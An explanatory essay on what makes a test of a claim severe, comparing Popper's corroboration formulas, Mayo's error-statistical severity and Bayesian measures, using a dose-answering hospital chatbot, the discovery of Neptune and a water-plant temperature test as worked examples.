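# Test severity: what makes a test of a claim severe, and why severity is hard to measure

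## Why passing a test may show nothing

In the philosophy of science and statistics, a test of a claim is severe if the claim would probably fail if it were false. The term comes from Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances when scientists try to refute their own theories. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, later based her version on the error rates of statistical methods. Bayesians, who use probability to express how far evidence should change a belief, have their own version. All of them can accept that data may agree with a claim without being evidence for it. They disagree about what severity is a property of and how far it can be quantified.

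Suppose a hospital is considering buying a chatbot whose maker says it never gives a wrong drug dose. A pharmacist asks it twenty easy questions about the usual adult doses of common medicines, and it answers them all correctly. The maker announces that the claim has passed a test. Before the hospital is reassured, someone should ask what would have happened if the claim were false.

Suppose the claim is false in the following way. Of every 1,000 dose questions that ward staff ask, 900 concern adults and 100 concern children, whose doses depend on body weight. The chatbot gets 2 of the adult questions and 8 of the children's questions wrong, so 1 answer in 100 is wrong overall. If the pharmacist picked twenty adult questions at random, the chatbot would still get them all right about 96 times in 100, and presumably more often if the questions were easy. The pharmacist was therefore likely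 to see no errors even if the claim was false.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, ties evidence to this quantity, "the probability of looking convincing even when the target is absent". Here that probability is 96%, so the clean result gives almost no information about the claim.

More questions would help, but the number needed rises quickly as the tolerated error rate falls. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires evaluators to fix the highest error rate they will tolerate before they start. If no trial fails, 29 trials are enough to support an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, but a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. Twenty correct answers are too few even for the 10% limit, and no finite number can establish that errors never happen. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the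 ones staff will ask, so even 3,000 questions about adults would leave the children's doses untested.

### What "it passed" can mean

The maker's announcement does not distinguish between the claim being refutable, being compatible with the data, passing a test, and passing a severe test.

Popper made refutability, or falsifiability, the mark of a scientific theory. "The chatbot never gives a wrong dose" is refutable because a single wrong dose would contradict it, but "The chatbot supports safer prescribing" is not, at least until somebody specifies an event that would count against it. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalled describing a child's case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper objected that Adler's theory could explain anything, including both a man who pushes a child into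 the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, so astronomers' photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it by showing no such shift. But refutability is a property of the claim alone, so a claim can be refutable before anyone has tested it.

Compatibility with the data is even easier to achieve. Twenty correct answers about adult doses are compatible with the claim that the chatbot is never wrong, but also with the claim that it gets one child's dose in twelve wrong, or that it knows the common medicines and guesses at the rest. Popper observed that confirmations of this sort are easy to obtain for nearly every theory if one looks for them.

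A claim can pass a test only if somebody has set up a procedure with an outcome that would count as failure. The pharmacist did that, and it was not enough. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, describes a real case with higher stakes. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients joined clinical trials at Duke University that promised cancer treatment tailored to the individual. The trials relied on a model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins that was supposed to predict how a patient would respond to different chemotherapies. Developers usually check such a model by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data and test the model on it. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers kept only the samples that fitted the model best and threw out more than half. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the held-back data properly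 separate, the model predicted no better than chance. Mayo applies the phrase "bad evidence, no test" to the developers' check, which the model had passed after they removed the cases most likely to make it fail.

A test is severe only if the claim being tested would probably fail it if the claim were false. The pharmacist could have come much closer to a severe test, with no extra work, by asking twenty questions about children. At the error rates above, the chatbot would have answered all twenty correctly only 19 times in 100. Popper advised looking for "faults where these might be expected in the light of all our knowledge", in a passage that Mayo (2006) takes as a starting point in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the same rule to predictive software. It treats as a hypothesis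 the claim that an algorithm predicts what its makers intend, and builds a test that an algorithm predicting something else would very probably fail.

Popper called the standing a claim earns in this way corroboration, and insisted that it is not a probability that the claim is true. A claim can be probable without being well tested. Physicists thought the existence of the Higgs particle probable, if not necessary, long before they regarded it as well tested, which Mayo dates to around 2012. Similarly, the hospital might have good reasons to think the chatbot reliable, such as its maker's record with other products, but the twenty easy questions would still have added almost nothing to them.

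### The vocabulary of a test

Nobody can question everything at once, so investigators accept some things for the moment while they test others. Popper called what they accept background knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of an experimenter who assumes that the apparatus works. The pharmacist likewise assumes that the hospital will receive the same version of the chatbot that answered the questions. Despite the name, background knowledge is not settled, and anyone who suspects that one of these assumptions is causing trouble may question it.

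An auxiliary assumption is narrower. It is a statement, other than the claim, that the tester needs to derive the prediction or read the result. The pharmacist marks the answers against a printed table of doses, and so has to assume that the table is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes an example from astronomy. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated using Newton's laws. They had also assumed that no unknown planet was pulling on it. They gave up that assumption, kept the laws, worked out where another planet would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Deciding which statement to blame for a failed prediction seldom works out this well.

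Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The chatbot's answers are wrong 1% of the time overall, but 8% of the time given that the patient is a child. The reverse probability, that the patient is a child given that an answer is wrong, is 80%. People easily confuse the two, and this does real harm in testing. The probability that an unreliable chatbot passes is not the same as the probability that a chatbot that passed is unreliable. Calculating the second also requires an estimate of how common unreliable chatbots were before testing.

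In its technical sense, the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis is true, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Given twenty correct answers to random adult questions, the hypothesis "never wrong" has a likelihood of 1, and the hypothesis with the error rates above has a likelihood of 0.96. The likelihoods of rival hypotheses need not add up to 1. Mayo (2025) points out in *Severe Testing* that any hypothesis that fits the data perfectly has a likelihood of 1, and many rivals can do so together, whereas they could not all have a probability of 1. The statistician George Barnard remarked that there is always the rival hypothesis that things simply had to turn out as they did, which fits any result perfectly.

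A test can go wrong by passing a false claim or by failing a true one. Easy questions can let a false claim pass. A misprint in the dose table would make a true claim fail, because the chatbot's correct dose wouldn't match the table. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built a theory of statistical testing around these two mistakes from 1928 to 1934. According to Amstat News, they called rejecting a true hypothesis the first kind of error and accepting a false one the second kind. An error probability is how often a procedure would make a given mistake if someone repeated it many times.

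Neyman and Pearson also introduced the term "power" for the probability that a test rejects a hypothesis when the hypothesis is false. Against the chatbot described above, twenty random adult questions have a power of about 4%, and twenty children's questions about 81%. Power is always calculated for a particular way the hypothesis could be false. A chatbot that got half of all children's doses wrong would be almost certain to fail the children's test, while one that got a single dose in a thousand wrong would pass it 98 times in 100. Severity in Mayo's sense differs from power because it also depends on the test's actual result, whereas power describes a planned test. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of Mayo's 1996 book of that title, admits that its reviewer thought the two were the same until Mayo corrected the mistake.

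### Ranking tests and measuring severity

The pharmacist has at least three tests to choose from, each made up of twenty random questions. The table gives the chance that each test exposes the chatbot, first at the error rates assumed so far and then at half those rates.

| Source of the twenty questions | Chance of exposing the fault | The same, with errors half as common |
|---|---|---|
| Adult doses only | 4% | 2% |
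| Everything staff ask | 18% | 10% |
| Children's doses only | 81% | 56% |

All the percentages change from one column to the next, but the order of the tests stays the same. A pharmacist who knew only that the chatbot has more trouble with children's doses could rank the three tests without these figures. To assign a number to each test, the pharmacist would have to know or assume how often a faulty chatbot errs, which is close to what the test was meant to find out.

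We may not even be able to rank the tests by how hard they are. If a fourth test covered doses for patients with failing kidneys, and nobody knew whether the chatbot handles those doses worse than doses for children, we couldn't tell which of the two tests was harder.

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) sorted scales by what one can do with the things on them. If one can only put them in order, the scale is ordinal. The classic example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10 and ranks a mineral above those it can scratch. *From Ordinality to Quantity* notes that the step from 7 to 8 on this scale is not the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Degrees centigrade mark equal steps, but their zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Length has equal steps and a true zero, so a two-metre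 plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank.

On an ordinal scale, any other numbers in the same order would serve as well. If the three tests in the table are labelled 1, 2 and 3, a chatbot that has passed the middle test twice averages 2, and so does one that has passed the children's test and the adult test once each. With the labels 1, 2 and 10, the second chatbot leads by 5.5 to 2. With 1, 9 and 10, the first leads by 9 to 5.5. All three labellings keep the tests in the same order, so the order alone doesn't determine which chatbot has the higher average. If tests can only be ranked by severity, then "twice as severe" has no meaning, and an average severity depends on the choice of labels. Stevens conceded that researchers often get fruitful results from averaging ranks, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

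The percentages in the table are different because they are probabilities, which have a true zero and equal steps. If someone specifies exactly how the claim is false, severity can seem to be a quantity much like length. The dispute is over what the number still means when nobody can specify that.

### What each party attaches severity to

Suppose the pharmacist asks the twenty children's questions and the chatbot gets them all right. Popper would assess severity from statements, namely the claim, the report that all twenty answers were right, and the background knowledge. In his account, the test was severe if that report was highly improbable given what people knew before they had the claim. Mayo attaches severity to the procedure. She would want to know how the pharmacist chose the questions and whether an earlier set containing a mistake went unreported, because both affect how often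 the procedure would pass a bad chatbot. Bayesians consider the weight of the evidence, which many measure by the Bayes factor, the likelihood of one hypothesis divided by the likelihood of another. The Bayes factor favours "never wrong" over the faulty chatbot by about 5.3 to 1 for the children's questions and by barely more than 1 to 1 for the adult questions.

Evidence can strongly favour a claim without testing it severely, even in a very small example. Mayo takes one from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend the Bayesian version of severity. Somebody sees one white swan. That sighting is impossible if all swans are black, so the Bayes factor in favour of "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" is infinite. Mayo objects that seeing one white swan does almost nothing to show whether the true figure is 90% or 30%.

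## Popper: a severe test is one the claim would probably fail

Popper (1959) argues in section 82 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that how well a claim is corroborated depends more on the severity of its tests than on the number it has passed. He judged the claim that the electron carries the charge measured by the physicist Robert Millikan to be better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black, though the crow claim has far more observations in its favour. Everybody expects the next crow to be black, but a measurement of the electron's charge could give any of a huge number of values, nearly all of which would contradict Millikan's.

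Popper argued that experimenters can test a claim more severely if it rules out more, because it has more ways to fail. A claim's testability only sets an upper limit on its corroboration, since a highly testable claim may have faced few tests or may already have failed one. In section 83 he adds that the first few passes count for much more than later ones, unless the later ones come from a new field of application. Palmists and soothsayers get no credit for their successes because their predictions are so vague that they would probably come true anyway.

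In the original 1934 German edition, Popper held that nobody could calculate a degree of corroboration. He thought that some pairs of claims could not be ranked at all, and that one could speak only roughly of positive and negative degrees. In a footnote he added to the English edition, he still thought this correct for practical purposes, but he now believed that a suitable definition would let people compare Newton's theory of gravitation with Einstein's, and would even yield numbers for statistical hypotheses.

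### When a result supports a claim

In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), largely written in the 1950s, Popper argues that whether seeing a white swan supports the claim that all swans are white depends on what people had reason to expect. If accepted theories suggest that the bird on a certain pond is a black swan, then finding a white swan there may support the claim, and so may finding a black cormorant. Without such an expectation, neither sighting necessarily supports it. For Popper, only the results of genuine attempts to refute a claim can count in its favour. Mayo complains that Popper's followers never managed to justify this principle.

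Section 31 of that book states the idea as two conditions. Let h be the claim, b the background knowledge and e the report of the result. Popper writes p(e,b) for the probability of e given b, and hb for h and b together.

Popper's first condition is that the result e follows from the claim h together with background knowledge b. This is not enough, because e might follow from b alone, and then the claim would have contributed nothing. His second condition is therefore that e is improbable without the claim. Its probability given b alone, p(e,b), must be below one half, and the smaller it is, the stronger the support. Popper does not require e to be impossible if the claim is false, which he considers far too strong a condition. The discovery of Neptune strongly supported Newton's theory, even though Neptune's position also follows from Einstein's theory, which contradicts Newton's.

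The discovery of Neptune also shows why the second condition matters. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier had separately calculated the planet's position, and Johann Galle found it there. But James Challis, to whom Adams had given his results, had already seen it close to the calculated place. Challis took it for a star because it did not appear to move, and he did not compare the observation with his later ones of the same region, which would have revealed the motion. As Popper explains, Challis's background knowledge made an unknown faint star near that spot quite probable, so seeing one meant little unless it moved. Galle saw the same object but reported a planet, which was improbable without the calculations.

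The eclipse of 1919 fits the conditions less neatly. Einstein predicted that stars on opposite sides of the sun would appear farther apart during an eclipse than in the night sky, by twice the amount derivable from Newton's theory. Popper wrote that nobody had thought of such an effect before, but later added a note that Johann von Soldner had calculated the bending of light particles near the sun in 1801. The measurements were also somewhat doubtful and did not match Einstein's figure exactly, so strictly speaking they did not follow from his theory. Section 32 deals with this by comparing probabilities. The measurements were much closer to Einstein's prediction than to Newton's, so they were more probable on Einstein's theory and corroborated it better.

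Popper's second condition differs from the idea that a false claim would probably fail, because it concerns the probability of the result given background knowledge, which may leave open that the claim is true. Suppose the pharmacist in the hospital chatbot example thinks it equally probable that the chatbot is never wrong and that it gets 8% of children's doses wrong. The faulty version would have a 19% chance of answering all twenty children's questions correctly, and the perfect version would always do so. The average probability of a clean result is therefore about 59%, so the test fails Popper's condition even though it would expose the faulty chatbot about four times out of five.

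Popper can avoid this problem for scientific laws. He argued that a universal law makes infinitely many assertions in an infinite universe and so has a probability of zero. If a claim has a probability of zero, the result is as probable on background knowledge as it is if the claim is false. The claim about the chatbot covers one product and a limited number of questions, so arguing that its probability is zero is much harder. A pharmacist who already trusts the chatbot will then count the same test as less severe than a sceptical colleague does.

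### The formulas

Popper's formulas replace the cut-off at one half with a matter of degree. The simplest comes from new appendix ix of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, where Popper calls it the explanatory power of the claim with respect to the evidence:

E = (p(e,h) − p(e)) / (p(e,h) + p(e))

The term p(e,h) is the likelihood of the claim, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true, and p(e) is the probability of the result without assuming the claim. The numerator is the amount by which the claim raises the probability of the result. Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities keeps E between −1 and +1. E is 0 if the claim makes no difference to the result's probability, −1 if the claim rules the result out, and close to +1 if the claim guarantees a result that was otherwise very improbable.

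Neptune can serve as an example, with invented figures. Suppose that, before taking Newton's theory and Adams's calculations into account, Challis had a 70% chance of finding some unlisted star near the calculated place and a 0.1% chance of finding a moving one (the planet). If the theory and calculations together made both findings certain, E is 0.18 for the star and 0.998 for the planet.

Popper's measure of corroboration, C, starts from the same difference. He published more than one version, and in section 31 of *Realism and the Aim of Science* Popper prefers this one, which includes background knowledge:

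C = (p(e,hb) − p(e,b)) / (p(e,b) + p(e,hb) − p(eh,b))

The new term, p(eh,b), is the probability that the result and the claim are both true. Popper admits that the denominator has no intuitive meaning and that he chose it because it gives the right results. For example, when a very precise measurement contradicts a claim, p(e,hb) is zero, but p(e,b) is also close to zero, because any exact value was improbable beforehand. The plain difference between them would therefore be almost zero, as if the measurement had no bearing on the claim, whereas C is −1, as it is for every refutation. The highest possible score is 1 − p(h,b), so a bold claim can score higher than a cautious one, and a statement that is true by definition always scores 0.

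A die shows why C is not a probability. If we learn only that a roll is even, the probability of "six" rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of "not six" falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports "six" and undermines "not six", even though "not six" is still twice as probable. Popper argued that a measure of support must not favour the statement that the evidence undermines. C meets this requirement here, since it is 0.375 for "six" and −0.18 for "not six".

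In the addenda to *Conjectures and Refutations*, which appeared in 1963, Popper also gave formulas for severity itself. One has the same form as E, with background knowledge added, and he called the result S:

S = (p(e,hb) − p(e,b)) / (p(e,hb) + p(e,b))

The other measure is the ratio of p(e,hb) to p(e,b). C. L. Hamblin and I. J. Good had independently suggested using the logarithm of such a ratio, and Popper thought this a highly adequate measure of explanatory power. The table shows all three measures for the pharmacist's tests. The prior probability of the claim "never wrong" is set to zero, so p(e,b) is the chance that the faulty chatbot answers all twenty questions correctly.

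| Source of the twenty questions | p(e,b) | S | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult doses only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Everything staff ask | 0.82 | 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.29 |
| Children's doses only | 0.19 | 0.68 | 5.30 | 2.41 |

### Why the formulas rank tests without measuring them

All three formulas put the tests in the same order, and only the children's test meets the condition that p(e,b) is below one half. But the formulas disagree about how much more severe one test is than another. Compared with the test drawn from everything staff ask, the children's test is about 6.8 times as severe by the first formula, 4.3 times by the second and 8.3 times by the third. Popper's account does not establish which of these figures is right, and he accepted this. He thought that all the satisfactory definitions of corroboration agreed about order, and that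 simplicity was the only philosophical reason to choose one over another.

Even the agreement about order has exceptions. Popper's first definition of C multiplies E by 1 + p(h)p(h,e). When the claim has zero probability, as he thought universal laws do, this gives the same score as his later definition. For other claims the scores can differ. If a counter is equally likely to be blue, green, red or yellow, and the evidence is that it is blue or green, the claim that it is blue scores 0.375 on the first definition and 0.40 on the later one. A universal law that correctly predicts a result whose probability was otherwise 0.44 scores 0.39 on both. The first definition therefore ranks the law above the claim about the counter, and the later one ranks it below.

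The scale is also a matter of choice. *Four Central Issues in Popper's Theory of Science* (Garcia-Duque, 2002), a dissertation defending Popper, proposes a scale from 0 to 1, with no negative degrees. A theory that has failed a test would get a score below 0.5 that reflects the severity of the tests it passed earlier, instead of the −1 Popper would give it.

A deeper difficulty is that in science we usually have no figures for the probabilities in the formulas. We could calculate p(e,b) for the chatbot because the example specified how often it errs. Popper had in mind a logical probability, which would depend only on what statements mean and not on facts about the world. In the second note of new appendix ix, he argues that logic alone cannot supply the numbers, using length as his example.

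If all we know about a rod is that it is between 0 and 10 units long, and we spread the probability evenly over that range, the probability that the rod is shorter than 5 units is 1/2. A better physical theory might then show that the old rulers were distorted, and that the correct length is the old reading squared, divided by 10. The range still runs from 0 to 10, but the old 5 is now 2.5. If we spread the probability evenly over the corrected scale, the probability that the rod is shorter than 2.5 units is only 1/4, even though the same rods fall below the mark as before. If a claim predicted that the rod would fall below the mark, the severity of the test by the first formula would rise from 0.33 to 0.60 because physicists had recalibrated their rulers.

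Background knowledge can help, for instance when we know that a die has six equally likely faces. But then the numbers depend on facts that somebody has accepted, and they can change if the accepted facts change.

The score also depends on how we describe the result. Suppose the claim is that a coin is fair, and the evidence is a complete record of 1,000 tosses in order. If the coin is fair, all sequences are equally probable. If we also treat them as equally probable without the claim, then p(e,h) equals p(e), and E and C are both zero. Popper points out that this happens whether the record shows 1,000 heads or an even split. The full record is therefore useless for the test, and we have to extract a summary from it.

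One possible summary of the record is "between 469 and 531 heads", a result that a fair coin produces about 95% of the time. To calculate p(e), the probability of the summary without the claim, Popper uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and treats every total from 0 to 1,000 as equally probable. The summary covers 63 of the 1,001 possible totals, so p(e) is about 0.06 and E is 0.88. The full record contains everything in the summary and much more, but its score is zero. Since different summaries of one record can have different scores, whoever chooses the summary affects the score. Popper himself remarks that nothing is easier than to select statistical evidence that favours a hypothesis.

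The same rule of Laplace's yields Popper's best-known figure for a universal law. If a law says that every test will succeed, then n successes in n tests are certain if the law is true. Without the law, the number of successes could be anything from 0 to n, which makes n + 1 possibilities, so Laplace's rule gives p(e) = 1/(n + 1). Putting these values into E gives

C = (1 − 1/(n + 1)) / (1 + 1/(n + 1)) = n/(n + 2)

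since C and E are equal for a law with zero probability. One pass gives 0.33, ten give 0.83 and twenty give 0.91. However many tests the law passes, C never reaches 1.

This formula depends only on the number of tests. If we treat "the chatbot never gives a wrong dose" as such a law, it gets 0.91 after twenty correct answers, whether they are about adult doses or children's doses. Popper states the result for a law that has passed n severe tests, so somebody has to judge their severity before using the formula. He also calls the method very crude for theories that are not statistical. The formula that is easiest to calculate therefore comes close to counting instances, which he had rejected when he compared the crows with the electron.

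### What Popper thought no formula could capture

In point 11 of the first note in new appendix ix, Popper says that a theory is better confirmed "the more ingenious our unsuccessful attempts at its refutation have been". His definition reflects part of this, because an ingenious experimenter tends to look for results that would be surprising if the theory were false. But he denies that anyone can completely formalise the idea of a sincere and ingenious attempt.

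Popper did try to get closer, in a footnote to the same point, with a formula that gives extra weight to crucial experiments. It multiplies a theory's scores in successive experiments by its score on the total evidence, then takes a root to produce a kind of average. An experiment counts only if its result was not already certain on earlier evidence. In a later addition to the footnote, Popper prefers a simpler solution. Anyone can calculate C for any claim and any evidence, but the number is a degree of corroboration only if the evidence reports the results of sincere attempts to refute the claim.

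Popper admitted that "sincerity is not the kind of thing that lends itself to logical analysis". He compared a genuine test to an unfair exam, set to fail the candidate. He also observed that his opponents, who treat the probability of a claim as a degree of rational belief, needed an informal condition of their own. They have to require that the evidence include everything the believer knows, and no formula can guarantee that either.

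Popper meant his theory to be objective, so a tester's feelings would be a poor basis for it, and his condition that tests be "sincere" can be applied without knowing what was going on in the tester's mind. Elsewhere in the appendix, he requires that the evidence report "the severest tests we have been able to design", which other people can challenge by designing a harder test. Garcia-Duque defends Popper on this point, arguing that if the first testers were half-hearted, critics can repeat the work and show that the tests could have been more severe. The pharmacist may have been sincere in asking twenty easy questions, but a colleague who thinks of asking about children has shown that a harder test was available.

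Popper's formulas have no term for how researchers produced a result, such as how many tests they ran before reporting one. This helps explain why Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration, or recording hypotheses and methods in advance, helps people judge severity in Mayo's sense but not in Popper's.

Like the ingenuity of the arrangement, the accuracy of the results and the connections to auxiliary assumptions can make a test severe and are hard to turn into a number. Popper says in section 83 that more precise theories can be better corroborated, and he discusses accuracy again in the third note of the appendix. He also argues in section 83 that the theories that can be well corroborated are those that make little use of auxiliary assumptions. He does not list the three factors together in these passages, and they are grouped here for convenience.

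Experimental ingenuity, accuracy and auxiliary assumptions all enter Popper's formulas through the same few probabilities. An ingenious experiment tests an otherwise unexpected consequence of the claim, which lowers p(e,b). Greater accuracy also lowers p(e,b) by narrowing the range of results that agree with the claim. In Popper's coin-toss figures, a precise result from a million tosses scores higher than a less precise one from a hundred. Auxiliary assumptions belong to b, and if one of them is doubtful, it is no longer clear that the claim predicts the result. The formulas take these probabilities as given, so someone still has to think of the experiment and judge how surprising its result would be.

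### Whether repeated tests let induction back in

Popper's central claim about science was that it does not need induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Several philosophers, including Alan Musgrave, Adolf Grünbaum and Anthony O'Hear, argued that his account of severity depends on induction.

Their objection starts from a point Popper accepted, that repeating a test brings diminishing returns. When an experiment has given the same result twenty times, everybody expects it again, so p(e,b) is high and the twenty-first test is not severe. The obvious reason twenty past results make the next one more probable is that people learn from repetition what to expect, and that is induction. If Popper refuses to say this, he seems to have no reason to treat the twenty-first test as less severe than the first.

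The problem appears in Popper's own arithmetic. By the formula n/(n + 2), where n is the number of passes, the first pass adds 0.33 to a law's score and the twenty-first adds only 0.004. This decline comes from Laplace's rule, which treats every number of passes as equally probable. Under that rule, the probability of a pass is 1/2 before any tests and 21/22, or about 95%, after twenty passes. Popper accepted the rule only for assigning a probability to a report on a whole sample, and rejected Laplace's use of it to predict the next test. But applying the rule to samples of twenty and of twenty-one also gives a prediction for the twenty-first test.

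Popper could have avoided this by treating the tests as independent, with a probability of 1/2 for each pass. In the second note of the appendix, he argues that statements with no logical connection should also be probabilistically independent. If the tests were independent, past passes would not change the probability of the next one, so the twenty-first test would be exactly as severe as the first and there would be no diminishing returns to explain.

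Garcia-Duque replies to the general charge of induction by insisting that corroboration is only a report on the past. Saying that a theory has passed severe tests does not predict how it will do in later ones. This is a good answer to critics such as Hilary Putnam, who thought that anyone who accepts a corroborated law must be expecting it to keep succeeding. It does not answer the objection about repeated tests, because in that case the expectation enters earlier, in the p(e,b) that determines how severe the next test is.

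A better reply uses Popper's idea of background knowledge. After enough repetitions, investigators start to take for granted a modest law of the form "this experiment, done in this way, gives this result". On Popper's view, this law is a conjecture they have accepted for the time being, not an inference from the repetitions, and they can withdraw it if the experiment ever goes differently. Once the law is part of the background knowledge b, the next result e follows from b by deduction, so p(e,b) is 1. Repeating the experiment is then no longer a severe test of anything that goes beyond the modest law.

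This keeps induction out of the logic, but severity no longer declines gradually, as it does in Popper's formula. It stays the same until the investigators accept the modest law, then drops to zero. They also have to decide when to accept it. If they wait for twenty passes instead of two because twenty make the law more believable, the critics are right and they are relying on induction. If they have merely agreed to stop questioning a result that nobody disputes any more, they are not, but then the severity of the twenty-first test depends partly on that agreement. This may not have troubled Popper, who took background knowledge to rest on common agreement anyway. But two groups with the same records could disagree about how severe the next test would be without either having made a mistake.

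They should find it easier to agree about a test of a new kind. Popper said that diminishing returns do not apply to new fields of application, and Garcia-Duque says that a well-corroborated theory remains testable through predictions nobody has checked yet. If the chatbot has answered hundreds of questions about children's doses correctly, the pharmacist may reasonably assume it will answer the next one correctly too. That assumption does not cover patients with failing kidneys, so a question about their doses could still be a severe test.

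## Mayo: severity is a test procedure's ability to find the error

Popper could explain why a question about failing kidneys would test the chatbot harder than one more question about children. Mayo objects that Popper could not show that any test was severe, meaning that a false claim would probably have failed it. As Mayo reads him, Popper asked only that the result fit the claim and that the claim's existing rivals fail to predict it. A claim can meet both requirements before anybody has looked for its faults. For example, the first explanation offered for a new phenomenon has no rivals, so it automatically counts as the best tested.

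Mayo traces the problem to Popper's method, which compares statements and leaves out how the experimenters got their result. Barnard's rival hypothesis, that things had to turn out as they did, shows why this matters. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin a hundred times and then claims it had to land heads on exactly the tosses that came up heads. Popper's formula S gives this hypothesis nearly the highest possible score, yet anyone can write one like it after any hundred tosses of any coin. Popper would have excluded it through his informal requirement that tests be sincere, but Mayo wants the definition of severity itself to exclude it.

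Popper's followers, known as critical rationalists, did not close the gap. One of them, Alan Musgrave, argued that it is reasonable to believe the claim that has best withstood serious criticism, but denied that this rule for choosing claims is reliable. He conceded that his defence of the rule was circular, and that the same defence would work for a rule to believe anything Alan Musgrave writes in a paper. Mayo replies that a defence available to every rule is a test with no severity, because a bad rule would pass it too. Popper told her privately that he regretted never learning statistical methods, and she built her own account on them.

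### The definition

Mayo developed the formal version with Aris Spanos, an econometrician. According to Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, a claim passes a severe test with a given result if

1. the result agrees with the claim, and
2. the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well with the claim if the claim were false.

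Applying the second condition requires considering results that the procedure could have produced but did not. The coin hypothesis fails this condition because someone who writes the hypothesis after the tosses will always get perfect agreement.

Mayo derives a weak and a strong principle from this idea. According to the weak principle, data that agree with a claim are not evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to find such agreement and had little or no ability to find flaws. According to the strong principle, if a test was highly capable of finding flaws in a claim but found few or none, the result is evidence for the claim. The weak principle is easier to justify, and Mayo says that readers who accept only that one can still accept much of her argument. The strong principle goes beyond what Popper allowed, because he treated corroboration as a report on past tests, whereas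 Mayo considers an inference from a severe test to be a justified induction.

In her everyday example, Mayo weighs herself on three scales before a trip to Britain and gets nearly identical readings. All three also show an extra three pounds when she holds three copies of her one-pound book. When she returns, every scale shows a gain of four to five pounds, and still weighs the books correctly. She concludes that she has gained about four pounds. If she had not, all three scales would have to weigh her incorrectly but the books correctly, which would be an absurd coincidence.

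The example also shows how she differs from Neyman, who justified statistical tests as rules of behaviour because people who follow them will seldom make mistakes in the long run. Mayo finds it absurd to say that the weighing procedure would rarely mislead her over many trips but provides no evidence about her weight today. In her view, a low error rate matters because it shows that the procedure could have revealed a mistake in this case.

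### A worked example: the water temperature

After an accident at a water plant, engineers repair the cooling system, which is supposed to keep the average temperature of the discharged water at or below 150 degrees Fahrenheit. They take 100 measurements at random times. Individual measurements vary around the true average with a known standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 measurements has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1 degree. The engineers decide to treat an average of 152 or more as a sign that the water is too hot, and they observe an average of exactly 152.

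The result agrees with the claim that the true average is above 150. For the second condition, suppose the claim is false. The hardest false case to detect is a true average of exactly 150, because anything lower would make low readings more probable. In that case, the observed average of 152 would be two standard deviations above the true average, and the procedure would have given a lower figure about 98% of the time. The severity of "above 150" is therefore 0.98.

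The same calculation works for any other limit. If m stands for the limit in the claim "the true average is above m", then

severity = P(sample average ≤ 152, if the true average is m)

The table gives the results and the severities for an observed average of 153. The last column shows the test's power, which here is the chance of a sample average of 152 or more if the true average equals the limit.

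| Claim | Severity if the sample averages 152 | Severity if it averages 153 | Power at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Above 152 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

In Mayo's example, a true average temperature above 153 would be an emergency for the ecosystem. An observed average of 152 is good evidence that the water is too warm but very poor evidence of an emergency, because a true average of exactly 153 would produce an observed average above 152 about 84% of the time.

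For Mayo, 0.84 is how often the procedure would have given a lower reading if the water were at 151 degrees. She assigns no probabilities to claims, so none of these figures is the probability that a claim is true. A Bayesian who began by treating all temperatures as equally probable would calculate the same figures but interpret them as probabilities that the claims are true.

### Why severity is not power

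Power takes no account of the actual reading, so when the test signals a problem, high power can go with low severity. The test has a power of 0.84 to detect a true average of 153 degrees. Because it would so often signal a problem at 153 degrees, a reading that just reaches the cut-off cannot show that the true average is above 153.

Very large samples make this more obvious. With 10,000 measurements instead of 100, the sample average would have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a reading of 150.2 would count as strongly against "150 or below" as 152 did before. The severity of "above 150" is 0.98 in both cases, but the severity of "above 151" falls from 0.84 to practically zero. Mayo and Spanos use this relationship to correct the common mistake of treating a statistically significant result from a larger sample as evidence of a larger effect.

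The engineers also need to interpret a reading that gives no signal. Suppose the sample averages 151. This is poor evidence that the plant complies with the limit, because if the true average were just over 150, there would be only about a 16% chance of a reading above 151. The claim "at most 150" therefore has a severity of 0.16. The engineers have much better evidence for "at most 152", which has a severity of 0.84, and for "at most 153", which has a severity of 0.98.

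Neyman saw part of this. In papers from the 1950s that Mayo and Spanos rediscovered, he called it "a little rash" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test had failed to reject it, and advised checking the test's power first. But power is the same for every sample average below the cut-off. The engineers' test has a power of 0.50 against a true average of 152, whether the sample averages 151.9 or 149. The severity of "at most 152" is 0.54 when the sample averages 151.9 and 0.999 when it averages 149.

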